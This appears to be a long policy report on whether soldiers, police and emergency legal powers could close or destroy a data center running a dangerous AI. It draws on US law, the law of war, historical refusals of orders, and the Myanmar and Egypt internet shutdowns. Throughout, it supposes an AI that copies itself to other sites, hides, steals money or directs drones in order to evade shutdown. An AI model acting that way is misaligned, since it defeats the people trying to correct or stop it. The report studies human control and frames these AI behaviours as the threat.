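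The colonel might instead believe that the threat is a false alarm. Under a military judge's handbook that Maurer quotes, an "arbitrary and unreasonable" command is illegal, but courts are reluctant to second-guess a president's reasons. One soldier was convicted after refusing to wear a United Nations uniform for a deployment to Macedonia. He appealed to C.A.A.F., partly because the trial judge had treated the lawfulness of the deployment as a political question that courts should not answer, but the court upheld his conviction. A judge could similarly decline to decide whether the president was right about an AI.

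The answer would change if people were in the way. An order to shoot unarmed engineers who refused to leave the building would be much closer to Calley's case. Soldiers would have a duty to refuse it and a good chance of acquittal if tried for refusing. A government that wants its troops to obey therefore has a legal reason, as well as a moral one, to evacuate the building first.

### American powers to close, seize or destroy

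Under the Posse Comitatus Act, anyone who willfully uses federal troops to enforce the law inside the United States without express authority from the Constitution or Congress faces up to two years in prison.

The Insurrection Act is the main exception. The president may use the armed forces when he considers that rebellion or "unlawful obstructions" make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He may also take "such measures as he considers necessary" to suppress an insurrection or conspiracy that obstructs the law. A president could argue that this wording covers destroying a building. But the act was written with people in mind, and it is not obvious that software that has copied itself to a rented server counts as an insurrection. A company whose staff barricaded the doors against a court order would fit more easily. Somebody also has to be obstructing a law. The AI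 Kill Switch Act might provide that law, but Congress has not yet passed it. Before using troops, the president must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse within a limited time, which would warn both the AI and anybody guarding the data center.

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the president can use his powers over communications under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 without approval from Congress. The statute's text, in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606*, allows him to close radio stations and have their equipment removed in a war, a threat of war or any "other national emergency". He may do the same to any "facility or station for wire communication", or put it under government control, but only in a war or under a threat of war. An emergency caused by an AI that no foreign state controlled might therefore allow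 him to close mobile phone networks, which use radio, but not the wired networks that connect data centers.

A president might get around this limit by declaring a threat of war. Brookings' *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* notes that the act does not define "threat of war". Jessica Rosenworcel, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that a president would need only a favorable opinion from the attorney general, according to *Commissioner Rosenworcel Remarks at State of the Net conference*. Courts have also deferred to presidents on such questions. *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, cites a 1919 case in which the Supreme Court declined to review whether a president had abused a similar wartime power over telephone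 companies. Roosevelt (1942) invoked the act's power over wire communications three months after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

It is less clear that a data center counts as a facility for wire communication. A Senate committee quoted in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* understood section 706 to let the president shut down a network, but doubted that he could use it to direct companies outside the communications sector, such as power plants. A building that mostly runs AI models could be classed as inside or outside that sector. A firm that disobeys without trying to harm the country faces a penalty of $5,000, which is tiny for an AI company and far less than the AI Kill Switch Act would allow.

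Section 706 does not mention destruction, and parts of it suggest that destruction is not authorized. It requires the government to compensate owners for using their property. It also bars any action under the wire power whose effect would outlast that power, which ends at the latest six months after the war or threat of war. An order to close a data center could comply with that limit, but demolition is permanent. The only part of the section that mentions the armed forces lets the president use them in wartime to stop people from obstructing communications. Troops could, however, achieve much the same result as demolition by removing the servers.

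Police have a simpler legal way to take servers offline. If there is probable cause to connect the machines with a crime, a judge can issue a warrant that names the place to search and the things to seize. Officers can then break a lock if necessary, disconnect the servers and take them away. A warrant to seize evidence does not let them destroy it, and prosecutors would want it intact for a trial. Police are not subject to military law, so an officer who refused would usually risk discipline or dismissal rather than a court-martial.

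The oldest legal argument for destroying private property in an emergency is necessity. City officials have blown up houses to stop a fire from spreading, and courts have excused them. A government could argue that an AI copying itself from one data center to the next is like a spreading fire. That argument would be new, and a court would probably rule on it only after the data center had been destroyed.

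| Power | What must exist first | Control or closure | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurrection Act | Rebellion or obstruction that the courts cannot handle, in the president's judgment | Probably | Not mentioned, though a president could argue that it was necessary |
| Section 706, radio | War, threat of war or national emergency | Yes | Not mentioned, but allows removal of equipment |
| Section 706, wires | War or threat of war | Yes, if a data center counts as a communications facility | Not mentioned, but allows removal of equipment |
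| Warrant | Probable cause, in a judge's view | Yes, for the items listed | No, apart from damage needed to get in |
| Necessity | An immediate danger to the public | Probably | Possibly |

A careful government would thus order troops to close the site and remove the servers, since no statute here plainly authorizes burning it down. That choice would matter more to the government's lawyers than to the soldiers, because a sergeant ordered to burn the site down could not be expected to know that section 706 does not mention destruction.

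### When the law of war applies

The law of war limits what armed forces may attack, but it applies only during an armed conflict. A conflict between two states begins when either engages in hostilities against the other, so a strike on a foreign data center could itself start a conflict and be governed by the law of war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this reasoning to Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates, which began a conflict between the two states on February 28, 2026. The law of war therefore already applied when Iranian drones hit data centers there the next day. The United Nations Charter separately governs whether a state may use force on another's territory at all.

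A state can also be in an armed conflict with an organized armed group. An AI that belongs to no state or group fits neither category. The legal analyses of the 2026 strikes deal only with AI as a tool of states' forces. If such an independent AI commanded armed drones in a long series of attacks, a government could reasonably say that the AI was doing everything an armed group does. But under the law, an armed group is expected to have commanders who can enforce the rules and stand trial for breaking them. The fighting is also expected to reach some intensity, which it would not if the AI only stole money and copied itself. The case for an armed conflict would be easiest to make if the AI recruited people to fight for it, because those people could be the armed group and the data center part of their equipment.

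A government can justify attacking a data center as a military target only during an armed conflict. Otherwise, it has to rely on powers like those in the table. An AI run by an enemy state in wartime would therefore be easier to attack lawfully than one that nobody controlled.

### Whether a data center is a military objective

In an armed conflict, forces may attack only military objectives. A building or other object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it gives a definite military advantage. All other objects are civilian. A commercial data center can become a military objective because of how enemy forces use it or intend to use it.

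A hypothetical data center has 10,000 servers. An enemy's air force uses 500 of them to run an AI that selects targets, and the rest hold bank accounts, hospital records and shopping sites. The 500 servers clearly contribute to military action. A contract alone between the owner and the air force would not count as a contribution, according to Just Security, because the building itself has to serve the military. Destroying the data center would also bring a definite advantage if the AI is still running there, but not if the enemy only trained the AI there and then moved it elsewhere.

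*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues that backups in other buildings should not affect whether destroying one building offers a definite military advantage. Just Security agrees that the building would still qualify as a military objective, but argues that the attacker gains less from destroying it and so can justify less harm to civilians. If an AI had spread to a hundred sites, a strike on any one of them would be harder to justify than a strike on the only copy.

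An attacker who is unsure what a building contains must generally presume that it is civilian, and so may not bomb it. This rule could be the most serious obstacle in practice, because cloud companies do not publish what runs in which building and an AI would have reasons to hide.

Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the other 9,500 servers counts under the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States and Israel hold that a building used partly for military purposes is a military objective as a whole, so damage to its civilian parts doesn't count. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that it does. On either view, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths and injuries elsewhere, for example if a hospital lost systems that its patients needed. Inconvenience doesn't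 count, and Just Security would count cutting customers off from their bank accounts only if this led to something like severe hunger.

Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. In the Red Cross's view, a force that could disable the 500 servers by hacking them would have to do that instead of bombing the building. There is also a dispute about whether data is an "object". If it is, the loss of the hospital's records would count as damage in itself. UNIDIR also raises the possibility that military data could be a lawful target. An AI's weights might then be a military objective separate from the machines that store them.

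Moffet and Travers take a stricter position, writing that attacking data centers is "generally prohibited" and that Iran's strikes were probably war crimes. A bomb can't hit only particular servers, so in their view an attack may be indiscriminate, meaning that it can't be limited to a specific military target, even if the military really does use the data center. They add that water supplies and hospitals may depend on the same machines. Just Security says there is too little public information to judge the Iranian strikes. Its account of dual use is closer to the prevailing reading of the law, under which a building with both civilian and military uses becomes a target as a whole. Moffet and Travers have a stronger argument about proportionality, since a large commercial data center may support services that an attacker knows nothing about.

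Few of the people who carry out a strike could answer these legal questions. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which The Orders Project quotes, requires troops to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war, but limits that duty when a subordinate "is not competent to evaluate" whether a rule has been broken. An air crew that sees only coordinates and a roof can't make that judgment, so legal objections would have to come from the commanders and military lawyers who chose the target.

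### The dispute over officers' discretion

On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had all served in the military or intelligence services released a video urging serving personnel to "refuse illegal orders". The background included American strikes on suspected drug boats and the use of National Guard troops in American cities (Riebling, 2025, *Refusing Illegal Military Orders*). President Trump called the video seditious and wrote that such behavior was "punishable by death". He then told an interviewer that he was not threatening death, and a day later called for the lawmakers to be jailed.

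The lawmakers restated an existing rule, but it helps soldiers less than the video implied. Senator Mark Kelly said in the video that "our laws are clear". Maurer, who has advised commanders as a military lawyer, replies that American military law does not define an unlawful order exactly or make it a crime to fail to disobey one. Under Army doctrine, soldiers are to disobey orders that are "unlawful or immoral", but under the courts-martial manual, conscience is no excuse for disobeying. Maurer wants Congress to define unlawful orders and to punish both those who knowingly give them and those who fail to disobey them. South Korea has considered giving its soldiers an explicit right to refuse.

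The boat strikes also showed how a government can make an order harder to refuse. The Justice Department wrote an opinion that the strikes were legal, although most expert commentators concluded otherwise, according to Maurer. Earlier in 2025 the defense secretary had dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, saying they would be "roadblocks". A president who wanted to destroy a data center could first obtain a legal opinion approving it, and few officers would then feel able to call the order manifestly unlawful.

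Maurer suggests, from experience rather than a study, that soldiers question an order less when it comes from someone of high rank, the task is routine, and they trust the person giving it. An order to destroy a data center would probably come from the top, which favors obedience. But no soldier would find it routine, and a public quarrel about the AI would damage that trust.

Risa Brooks, Jim Golby and Heidi Urben warned in 2021 that officers were increasingly willing to pick and choose among lawful orders. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) contrasts this with the law professor Rachel VanLandingham's complaint that Congress has neglected its war powers and left the military as a weak last barrier against an illegal war. Both concerns would apply to an AI emergency. An elected government could not rely on officers to stop a dangerous AI if they obeyed only when they personally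 believed in the threat, but officers who always obeyed would let a president use an invented AI threat to shut down a rival's communications.

Shulkitas proposes a middle course, "deliberative friction". An officer who thinks a lawful order threatens the constitutional system would write to the commander about the concern and copy an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct. The commander would still decide whether to go ahead, and the officer would still obey. Inspectors or Congress could later compare many of these reports and notice a pattern that no single officer could see. This would help with a series of emergency orders that gradually brought the country's networks under one person's control. It would help less with a single order to destroy a data center, because the memo would probably reach an inspector after the servers were gone.

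## Past cases of troops refusing, splitting or obeying contested orders

Army officers have often disputed orders, usually ones from a leader to put down an uprising. Six cases between 1989 and 2011 ended very differently.

| Case | Who gave the order | What it required | What the army did | Other forces available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 1989 | Deng Xiaoping and other Communist Party leaders | Enforce martial law and clear Tiananmen Square | One general refused and other units stalled, but the army later obeyed | Many other army units |
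| Moscow, 1991 | Leaders of a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev | Seize the Russian parliament building | Special forces declined, and some units changed sides | None willing to attack |
| Belgrade, 2000 | Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president | Disperse the crowds | Shirked: it moved some troops but never sent them in | Police, who gave way |
| Egypt, 2011 | Hosni Mubarak, the president | Control the streets, and perhaps fire on protesters | Deployed, but let the protests continue | Police, who had fled, and armed thugs |
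| Bahrain, 2011 | The king | Suppress the protests | Obeyed | Saudi troops |
| Syria, 2011 | Bashar al-Assad, the president | Suppress the protests | Split | Loyal elite units |

Leaders usually send soldiers against a crowd only after the police have failed, and historians write more about orders that soldiers resisted than about orders they carried out without trouble. The cases can therefore show how refusals start and spread, but not how common they are.

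### A general's refusal in Beijing

On May 18, 1989, after a month of protests in Tiananmen Square, senior officers ordered Major General Xu Qinxian, the commander of the 38th Group Army, to send 15,000 troops into Beijing by May 20, with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armored vehicles. Xu refused to lead them, and a military court tried him in 1990. A video of the trial leaked in 2025, and *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), from Human Rights in China, transcribes much of it.

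Xu told the court that he had called the protests a political movement that needed a political solution. He had said that if the government had to use force, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He had wanted the party leadership, the government and perhaps the legislature to discuss the decision properly. He had also objected that the lines are clear in combat, while in Beijing "good people and bad people are mixed together". An officer ordered to blow up an evacuated data center could raise all of these objections except the last, which depends on the presence of a crowd.

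Xu refused to take part in the operation but didn't try to stop it. When his superiors insisted, he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, adding that he disagreed with it and would not command. The 38th Group Army went to Beijing without him. Xu told the court that he had thought the unit should obey and was only unwilling to go himself. He was defending himself against a serious charge, so he had reason to play down his resistance, but the commissar also testified that Xu had passed on the order. Xu received five years in prison, according to *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen’s protesters*.

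China's leaders could easily do without Xu because they had many other units. Kelley counts troops from 22 divisions of 13 group armies. The leaders also kept doubters apart. When eight senior officers signed a one-sentence letter asking Deng not to send the army in, he had two top commanders visit them one by one. Party elders reportedly disconnected many of the phones that senior officers used to talk to each other. If refusal is a coordination problem, isolating the officers made sense, because an officer who can't reach the others has to guess what they will do.

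Even so, the first attempt failed. At least seven divisions tried to enter the city on the night of May 19, but tens of thousands of residents blocked the roads. The soldiers sat in their convoys for days without provisions, then withdrew without trying to force their way through. On June 3 they tried again and shot at people who stood in their way. Estimates of the dead range from nearly 300, the government's figure, to more than 10,000.

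Kelley argues that the army shirked in May because the protests were peaceful and obeyed in June because residents had begun to attack soldiers, which made the unrest look like a danger to the state. Other scholars think that the leaders had told the troops to hold back in May, and China's president did tell them to use their weapons with great restraint. Kelley replies that the party would then have had no reason to investigate 3,500 officers afterward, but a nervous party might also investigate officers who had only grumbled. Commanders had also brought in more units, revised their plans and given the troops extra political instruction between the two attempts, which may also help explain why the army obeyed in June.

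Troops cleared the square more than two weeks after Xu's briefing. The party still got what it wanted, but if soldiers took that long to reach a data center, an AI that could copy itself would probably already be running elsewhere.

### Moscow in 1991

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defense minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, tried to take power from Gorbachev. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from the parliament building in Moscow, and large crowds gathered to protect it. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of August 20 with special forces, mainly the KGB's counterterrorism unit, Alpha, but Alpha's officers declined to attack. Some army units had already gone over to Yeltsin. The next morning the plotters withdrew the troops.

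Soldiers in Moscow had to decide which of two rival authorities was lawful, as soldiers might have to if a president and a legislature disagreed about an AI. Anisin (2022), in *Military Defection During the Collapse of the Soviet Union*, attributes their inaction partly to the army's habit of staying out of politics and partly to the reluctance of mostly Russian officers to use force against other Russians in the center of Moscow. He also points to April 1989, when soldiers and interior ministry troops broke up a rally in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia, and 19 people died. Gorbachev refused to acknowledge any part in ordering the violence, and the public blamed the army. Officers then became hesitant about operations at home, a reaction known as the "Tbilisi syndrome". An officer ordered to destroy a data center would have good reason to ask for the order in writing if the government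 had disowned its soldiers after an earlier unpopular operation.

The Moscow coup also shows a weakness in relying on specialists, even if Dworschak is right that they are less likely to defect. The plotters had few other units that could storm a defended building, so a few officers could stop the plan. Much of what historians know about Alpha's decision comes from its own officers, who had good reason to describe hesitation as refusal once the coup had failed.

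### Serbia in 2000

Milošević lost a presidential election in September 2000 and would not concede. On October 5 more than half a million protesters filled Belgrade, and some of them stormed the parliament and the state broadcaster. According to Kelley, Milošević kept telephoning General Nebojša Pavković, the chief of the general staff, to order him to act. In one call he asked, "Television is falling, have you moved yet?"

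The army prepared as an obedient force would. It raised alert levels, sent armored vehicles to patrol the president's neighborhood, and assembled tanks and paratroopers on the edge of the city. Unit commanders reported that they were ready, but Pavković never told them to go in. When Milošević asked at about 1:30 a.m. whether anything could still be done, Pavković answered, "I will do what I can", but continued to wait. In the morning the army announced that it would not interfere.

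Until that announcement, Pavković was shirking. He never said no, so Milošević spent the decisive hours on the phone to him instead of looking for someone else. Milošević probably had nobody else to turn to, because most of the police had surrendered or run away, and the night before, the commander of the main special police unit had promised an opposition leader that his men would not attack the crowd. Leaders waiting for news of a raid on a data center could lose a night in the same way, because a general who is stalling gives similar answers on the phone to one who is having real difficulties.

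### Three armies in the Arab uprisings

Historians disagree about what Mubarak ordered Egypt's army to do. He certainly sent it into the streets on January 28, 2011, after the police had collapsed. Soon after he fell, the generals announced that they had refused to open fire, and the army's chief of staff said that they had rejected orders to crush the protesters. The chief of staff later denied that there had been any such orders. Kelley believes the first account, and suggests that the later denials protected Mubarak and other former officials. But in early 2011 the generals also had a motive to invent an order, since refusing one made them heroes. If Mubarak never gave the order, the case is little evidence of whether soldiers would obey one.

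Egypt's generals spent much of the 2011 uprising looking for a compromise that would keep Mubarak in office, so the common view that the army sided with the protesters also needs qualifying. In 1977 the generals had put down riots over bread prices on condition that the president restore food subsidies, and 79 people died. A general who disliked an order to destroy a data center might bargain in the same way, for example by demanding that the president first get the legislature's approval. In 2011 Mubarak's supporters also tried a substitute for the army. They sent men on horses and camels to attack the protesters in Cairo's main square with whips and swords, but the protesters drove them off.

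Bahrain's well-funded army obeyed orders to act against protesters with few open objections. Its soldiers were volunteers and overwhelmingly Sunni, like the royal family, while most of the protesters were Shia. Saudi troops arrived in March 2011 to help, so Bahraini soldiers knew the king had other troops if they refused.

In Syria, Assad could rely on units stacked with Alawites, his own religious minority, to fight a largely Sunni uprising. Many Sunni soldiers deserted, some of them formed a rebel army, and the country fell into civil war. Such loyalties would affect whether troops obeyed an order to destroy a data center only if the dispute over the AI followed an existing division, for example between regions or parties. In that case, Syria suggests that a split could be worse than a united refusal, because each side would hold its own territory and could protect the machines there.

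### Police and interior troops

Police usually went in first and usually failed because there were too few of them. In Beijing, students broke through 18 police lines in one day. In Belgrade, some officers joined the protesters, but others fired tear gas and rubber bullets until the crowd overwhelmed them. Grewal (2023) observes in *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* that police regularly agree to repress protests, while armies vary more in what they do and kill more people when they obey. During Algeria's protests of 2019 and 2020, the police arrested hundreds of people and soldiers never fired on anyone.

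This is encouraging if the target is a data center with a few guards and no crowd, because police would have enough people for the job. But police forces have grievances too. In 1986 Egypt's riot police, who were badly treated conscripts, rioted after a rumor that their service would be extended. Mubarak needed about a quarter of the army to stop them.

One force can also deter another. *Staying Quartered* (Pion-Berlin, Esparza and Grisham, 2014) describes how some units in Ukraine in 2004 were at first ready to defend the government against protesters. Parts of the army and the intelligence services refused to cooperate, and the loyal units stood down because they feared a fight with fellow soldiers. An army that disapproved of a police raid on a data center might be able to stop it just by stationing troops outside.

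The 1989 Tiananmen crackdown led China's leaders to expand the People's Armed Police and give it the main responsibility for handling sudden unrest. Kelley takes this as a sign that they no longer trusted the army to do it.

### What the comparative studies found

Pion-Berlin and colleagues compared ten crises between 2000 and 2011 in which huge, mostly peaceful protests threatened a president, the police could not cope, and the president turned to the army. Seven armies disobeyed (Serbia, Argentina, Georgia, Ukraine, Ecuador, Tunisia and Egypt) and three obeyed (Bolivia, Iran and Bahrain). The researchers checked each case for five possible causes.

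| Possible cause of disobedience | Seven armies that disobeyed | Three armies that obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| The army thought the mission inappropriate | 7 | 0 |
| It felt responsible to the people, not the government | 6 | 0 |
| It was unhappy with its pay, equipment or conditions | 5, and 2 in part | 0 |
| The mission had no legal basis | 4 | 0 |
| Divisions in the forces discouraged action | 3 | 0 |

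The two groups differ very clearly, but ten cases can't show which of five overlapping causes mattered, and the researchers don't claim that they can. Some of the evidence is also close to circular. To show that Egypt's army felt responsible to the people, the researchers quote the army's promise during the uprising not to use force against them. The study covers only governments that were already close to falling, so disobedience in seven of the ten cases doesn't mean that armies disobey 70% of the time.

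In the paper's cases, all three obedient armies had legal authority to act, but so did three of the disobedient ones, in Georgia, Egypt and Ecuador. A sound legal opinion would therefore not guarantee that troops obeyed an order against a data center. Harsh discipline may help, at least for a time. In Bolivia, soldiers shot at least one comrade who refused orders, and the army stayed united, though the president still fell.

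Other cases contradict parts of this explanation. Chinese soldiers in 1989 earned the equivalent of less than five dollars a month and the defense budget was shrinking, so discontent over money should have led them to disobey. Pion-Berlin and colleagues write that Egypt's army did not see domestic repression as part of its job, but its actions in 1977 and 1986 suggest otherwise. On Serbia, they point to about 100 current and former paratroopers who let protesters take the parliament and the broadcaster, and argue that loyal soldiers held back to avoid fighting their own side. Kelley instead thinks the generals at headquarters decided that the protests were no danger to the state.

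If Pion-Berlin and colleagues are right about Serbia, a leader who wants a data center destroyed should choose a unit with no likely opponents nearby, but if Kelley is right, the leader would do better to spend the time convincing the generals that the AI threatens the country.

Nepstad (2013), in *Mutiny and nonviolence in the Arab Spring*, compared Egypt, Bahrain and Syria and picked out two of ten causes proposed by earlier writers. Troops who benefit from a government tend to stay loyal. Troops who get nothing from it are more likely to defect, but only if they think it is weak, and they judge this partly by whether foreign countries support the opposition or send soldiers to help the ruler. Bahrain fits this pattern well. In Egypt the officers had large business interests, which would predict loyalty. Grewal argues that armies with such privileges can go either way, and notes that Egypt's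 army showed restraint in 2011 and repressed protesters in 2013.

Foreign pressure may explain more of Egypt's restraint. The United States gave the army $1.3 billion a year, about a third of the country's defense spending, and Kelley reports threats to freeze the money if soldiers attacked the protesters. A foreign supplier could apply the same pressure to stop an army from destroying a data center that runs an AI. If a country's main ally owned the data center or doubted that the AI was dangerous, generals might fear losing the ally's spare parts more than disobeying their president.

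Anisin found defections in 13 of the 15 Soviet republics as the union collapsed. He counts failing to report for duty as defection, so many of his cases are men who avoided the draft because of brutal hazing or because they wanted to serve a newly independent state. In Georgia, 94% of draftees reported in 1989 and only 18.5% the next year. By his count, orders to repress protesters led to defections in only four republics. He concludes that there are several routes to defection, which is a reasonable objection to any theory with one main cause. Judging by his figures, a long public quarrel can also leave a government short of soldiers before it gives any order.

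*Divided loyalty* (Margulies and Johnson, 2025), the largest study, used daily data on more than 36,000 protest events in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015 to test whether soldiers who are socially close to the public are less violent toward protesters. It found less support for this than most of the other studies would predict. There was no evidence that conscription made violence less likely, and governments with conscripts were more likely to send soldiers against protests. Soldiers may have been slightly less violent where a larger share of the population served in the military, but the evidence was weak.

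This conflicts with the view, held by Grewal and many others, that conscripts bring the public's doubts into the army. Both could be true, since most of the 36,000 events were presumably ordinary protests and not crises that might bring down a government. Governments also choose which soldiers to send, and if they hold back units they distrust, data on deployed soldiers will miss some of the reluctance. Even so, the finding weakens the case that a conscript army would protect an AI the public likes.

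### Stanislav Petrov and doubt about the facts

Xu and the other officers could see protesters in the streets, and mostly disputed whether to use force against them. Soldiers ordered to stop an AI might instead doubt that any threat existed. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, made the best-known military decision of this kind while on duty at an early-warning center near Moscow on the night of September 26, 1983. The computers reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

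Petrov's job was to judge a warning that others might have acted on. He did not refuse an order to fire, because nobody had given one and he controlled no missiles. The closest equivalent in an AI emergency would be an analyst who decides whether to trust a monitoring system's warning, well before any troops receive an order.

Soldiers further down the chain would find it much harder to do what he did. He had technical training and a second source of evidence, and if he was wrong, the radar would soon show the missiles. An air crew told that a data center was running a rogue AI would have no such check, because the building would look the same either way. Waiting might not help them, since an AI quietly copying itself would produce no sign they could see.

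People remember Petrov's decision because he was right. An officer who used the same reasoning to dismiss a true warning would have used up most of the time his country had to respond. Petrov also had a strong reason to hold back in 1983, because acting on a false alarm could have started a nuclear war. Destroying a data center by mistake would do far less harm, so an unsure soldier would have a weaker reason to hold back.

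### Whether soldiers would treat machines differently

Nearly all of these refusals were about killing fellow citizens, so soldiers would probably be more willing to obey an order to destroy machines. Protesters know that soldiers dislike killing and try to make it harder for them by handing out roses or chanting that the army and the people are brothers, but they can't make soldiers reluctant to destroy a server this way.

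It would also matter whether the data center was at home or abroad. Every disobedient army in the study by Pion-Berlin and colleagues had rejected the job of keeping order among civilians. Occupying a suburban data center in the soldiers' own country, while technicians unplugged the machines and the owner's lawyers protested outside, would be much more like that job than bombing one abroad.

An order to act against property can also bring troops into conflict with people. A few days before he stalled in Belgrade, General Pavković took a small group of soldiers to the Kolubara coal mine to restore the coal supply. A strike there was threatening the fuel for more than half of Serbia's electricity. He threatened the miners and offered them a 10% raise. Within hours, thousands of local residents came to support them. He had too few men to face the crowd, and he left. A crowd could also gather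 at a data center if its staff or customers, or people who thought the threat was invented, learned of the operation in time. A missile strike without warning would avoid the crowd, but would also leave no time to check that the building was empty.

Several other motives in these cases would apply even to an order that did not involve killing people. Soviet officers feared taking the blame, Ukrainian units feared a clash with other units, and the generals in Belgrade and Cairo could see that their presidents might soon lose power. Any of these could make an officer hesitate to destroy machines, especially if the country's leaders disagreed in public about the danger.

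Soldiers might also worry about the people who depend on the machines. A lieutenant ordered to cut the power to a building that holds a hospital's records, the army's payroll and her parents' phone service can't tell how much harm this will do, because she doesn't know what backups exist. Unlike her, the soldiers who fired in Beijing could expect their own families to be safe, because they came from outside the city. This worry should matter little for a single building whose customers have copies of their data elsewhere, but a great deal for the shutdown of a national network, which would affect every soldier's family the same evening. When Egypt's government cut off phones and the internet in 2011, some people probably went into the streets just to check on their relatives.

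In March 1945 Adolf Hitler gave the best-known order to destroy a country's own infrastructure. He told his forces to wreck the transport, communications, factories and supplies in Germany that the Allies might use. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, thought Germans would need these things after the war and urged officials and commanders to ignore the order. Many did, although the army kept blowing up bridges. Speer later exaggerated his own part. Few people at the time expected Hitler to last long enough to punish them, but the episode still shows that people may avoid carrying out an order to destroy property they expect to need themselves.

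Apart from South Korea's martial law in 2024, the closest case to an order against a network is a small one from Estonia. In 1989 Moscow ordered Dzhokhar Dudayev, a Soviet general who commanded a strategic air division there, to shut down the republic's media networks. He refused, according to Anisin. The order did not require him to kill anyone. But Dudayev, a Chechen, sympathized with the Estonians who wanted independence, and he later announced on the republic's national radio that he would not let Soviet troops through its airspace. An officer who thought a data center served his own side in a political fight might protect it for the same reason, even if nobody was inside.

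## Cases in which forces attacked or shut down digital infrastructure

Dudayev refused to shut down Estonia's media networks, but most forces and companies known to have received similar orders carried them out. Egypt's government ordered companies to cut off the internet in 2011, soldiers in Myanmar forced their way into data centers in 2021, and Iranian drones hit Amazon's buildings in 2026. None of these orders was given to stop an AI, but the cases show how much of the work falls to soldiers, how much to civilian engineers, and how long the machines stay off.

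### Soldiers in Myanmar's data centers

Early on February 1, 2021, Myanmar's army arrested the country's elected leaders and took power. The same night it sent soldiers into data centers in Yangon and other cities. According to The Japan Times, they brought rifles and wire cutters, ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and cut wires without knowing what they were cutting. Employees at three firms gave Reuters photographs of the severed cables for *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* (2021). A single source said that staff at one data center resisted, and that soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors to threaten them.

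Neither account mentions a soldier who refused. The order was easy to obey because the work was quick and killed nobody. The soldiers also acted at 2 a.m., before most people knew about the coup, so a soldier who disliked the order had heard no public argument about it and had no reason to expect others to refuse. Troops sent against an AI after weeks of public argument would know much more about what others thought.

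Orders to shoot protesters met more resistance. By March, some police officers had fled to India, saying they had refused such orders, and a few soldiers had deserted. This fits the idea that security forces object less to destroying equipment than to killing people, although by March they had also had time to learn how unpopular the coup was.

Myanmar's first internet cut was uneven. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks shutdowns, collected measurements from several monitoring groups. At 5:30 a.m., one group measured connectivity at 14% in Magway and 26% in Mandalay, but at 82% and falling in Yangon, the largest city. Many regions had not yet lost service. The groups' estimates of when the outage began range from 2 a.m. to about 3:30, and one recorded a larger drop at around 6:50. Internet providers went down at different times and to different extents, which suggests that Myanmar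 had no central kill switch and that the army had to deal with each company separately. An AI running in Yangon would have had several hours to copy itself abroad.

International Crisis Group's *Myanmar's Military Struggles to Control the Virtual Battlefield* (2021) describes how the army cut off the internet but had to restore access by early afternoon, after factories closed and the banking system stopped. An earlier junta had kept the internet off for weeks in 2007, but few people in Myanmar used it then. A government that cut off a large data center to stop an AI could face the same pressure within hours if banks also relied on it, even if every soldier had obeyed.

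### How Myanmar's army came to rely on engineers

After the first night, the army mostly gave the companies orders instead of sending soldiers. The communications ministry, under a serving admiral, told operators to block Facebook, then Twitter and Instagram, and then to shut down the internet for more than 24 hours on the weekend of February 6. Nightly shutdowns followed from February 15. They ran from 1 a.m. to 9 a.m. at first, but the army moved the weekday end time to 6:30 a.m. after businesspeople lobbied for shorter shutdowns. In March the army cut off mobile data and public wi-fi, and in April wireless home connections. International Crisis Group cites an estimate that this left about 600,000 active connections, down from almost 25 million.

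When executives at two foreign operators, Norway's Telenor and Qatar's Ooredoo, protested, they were told to stay quiet or their companies could lose their licenses, according to Reuters. Someone in the industry explained why firms complied: "they can just come in with guns and cut the wires". The February raids took soldiers only a few hours, but they made that threat believable enough to keep engineers complying for months.

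The threat worked less well for complicated tasks. Almost every day the ministry sent operators long lists of addresses to block, because people were using virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around the ban on Facebook. There were far too many VPNs to block, so Facebook stayed easy to reach. The ministry would therefore have found it hard to tell if an operator had quietly skipped a third of a list. International Crisis Group also expected the army to struggle to recruit local experts for more selective controls, because so many people opposed the army.

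The shutdown may also have helped keep the army obedient. Some of the group's sources said that one motive for cutting mobile data was to keep ordinary soldiers from hearing about events around the country. Most soldiers live on bases with their families, and many had reportedly not been allowed to leave since late January. Without mobile data, they had few sources of news besides state media, and they were often required to watch the 8 p.m. news. In the worked example with 500 soldiers, a minister's resignation on live television changed what everyone expected the others to do. A government that shut down the network first could keep most soldiers from hearing about such a resignation.

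### Egypt's shutdown by instruction

Shortly after midnight on January 28, 2011, before a day of planned protests, Egypt's main internet providers disconnected from the rest of the world within minutes of each other, on the state's orders. Vodafone, which ran one of the mobile networks, said Egyptian law gave the authorities the right to issue such an order and that it was obliged to comply. One smaller provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days. Service returned on February 2.

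Egypt therefore shut down the internet faster and more evenly by giving instructions than Myanmar did by sending soldiers. Historians still argue about whether Egypt's generals refused an order to fire on the crowds, but the government cut off the internet without involving the army, so it did not need the generals' agreement.

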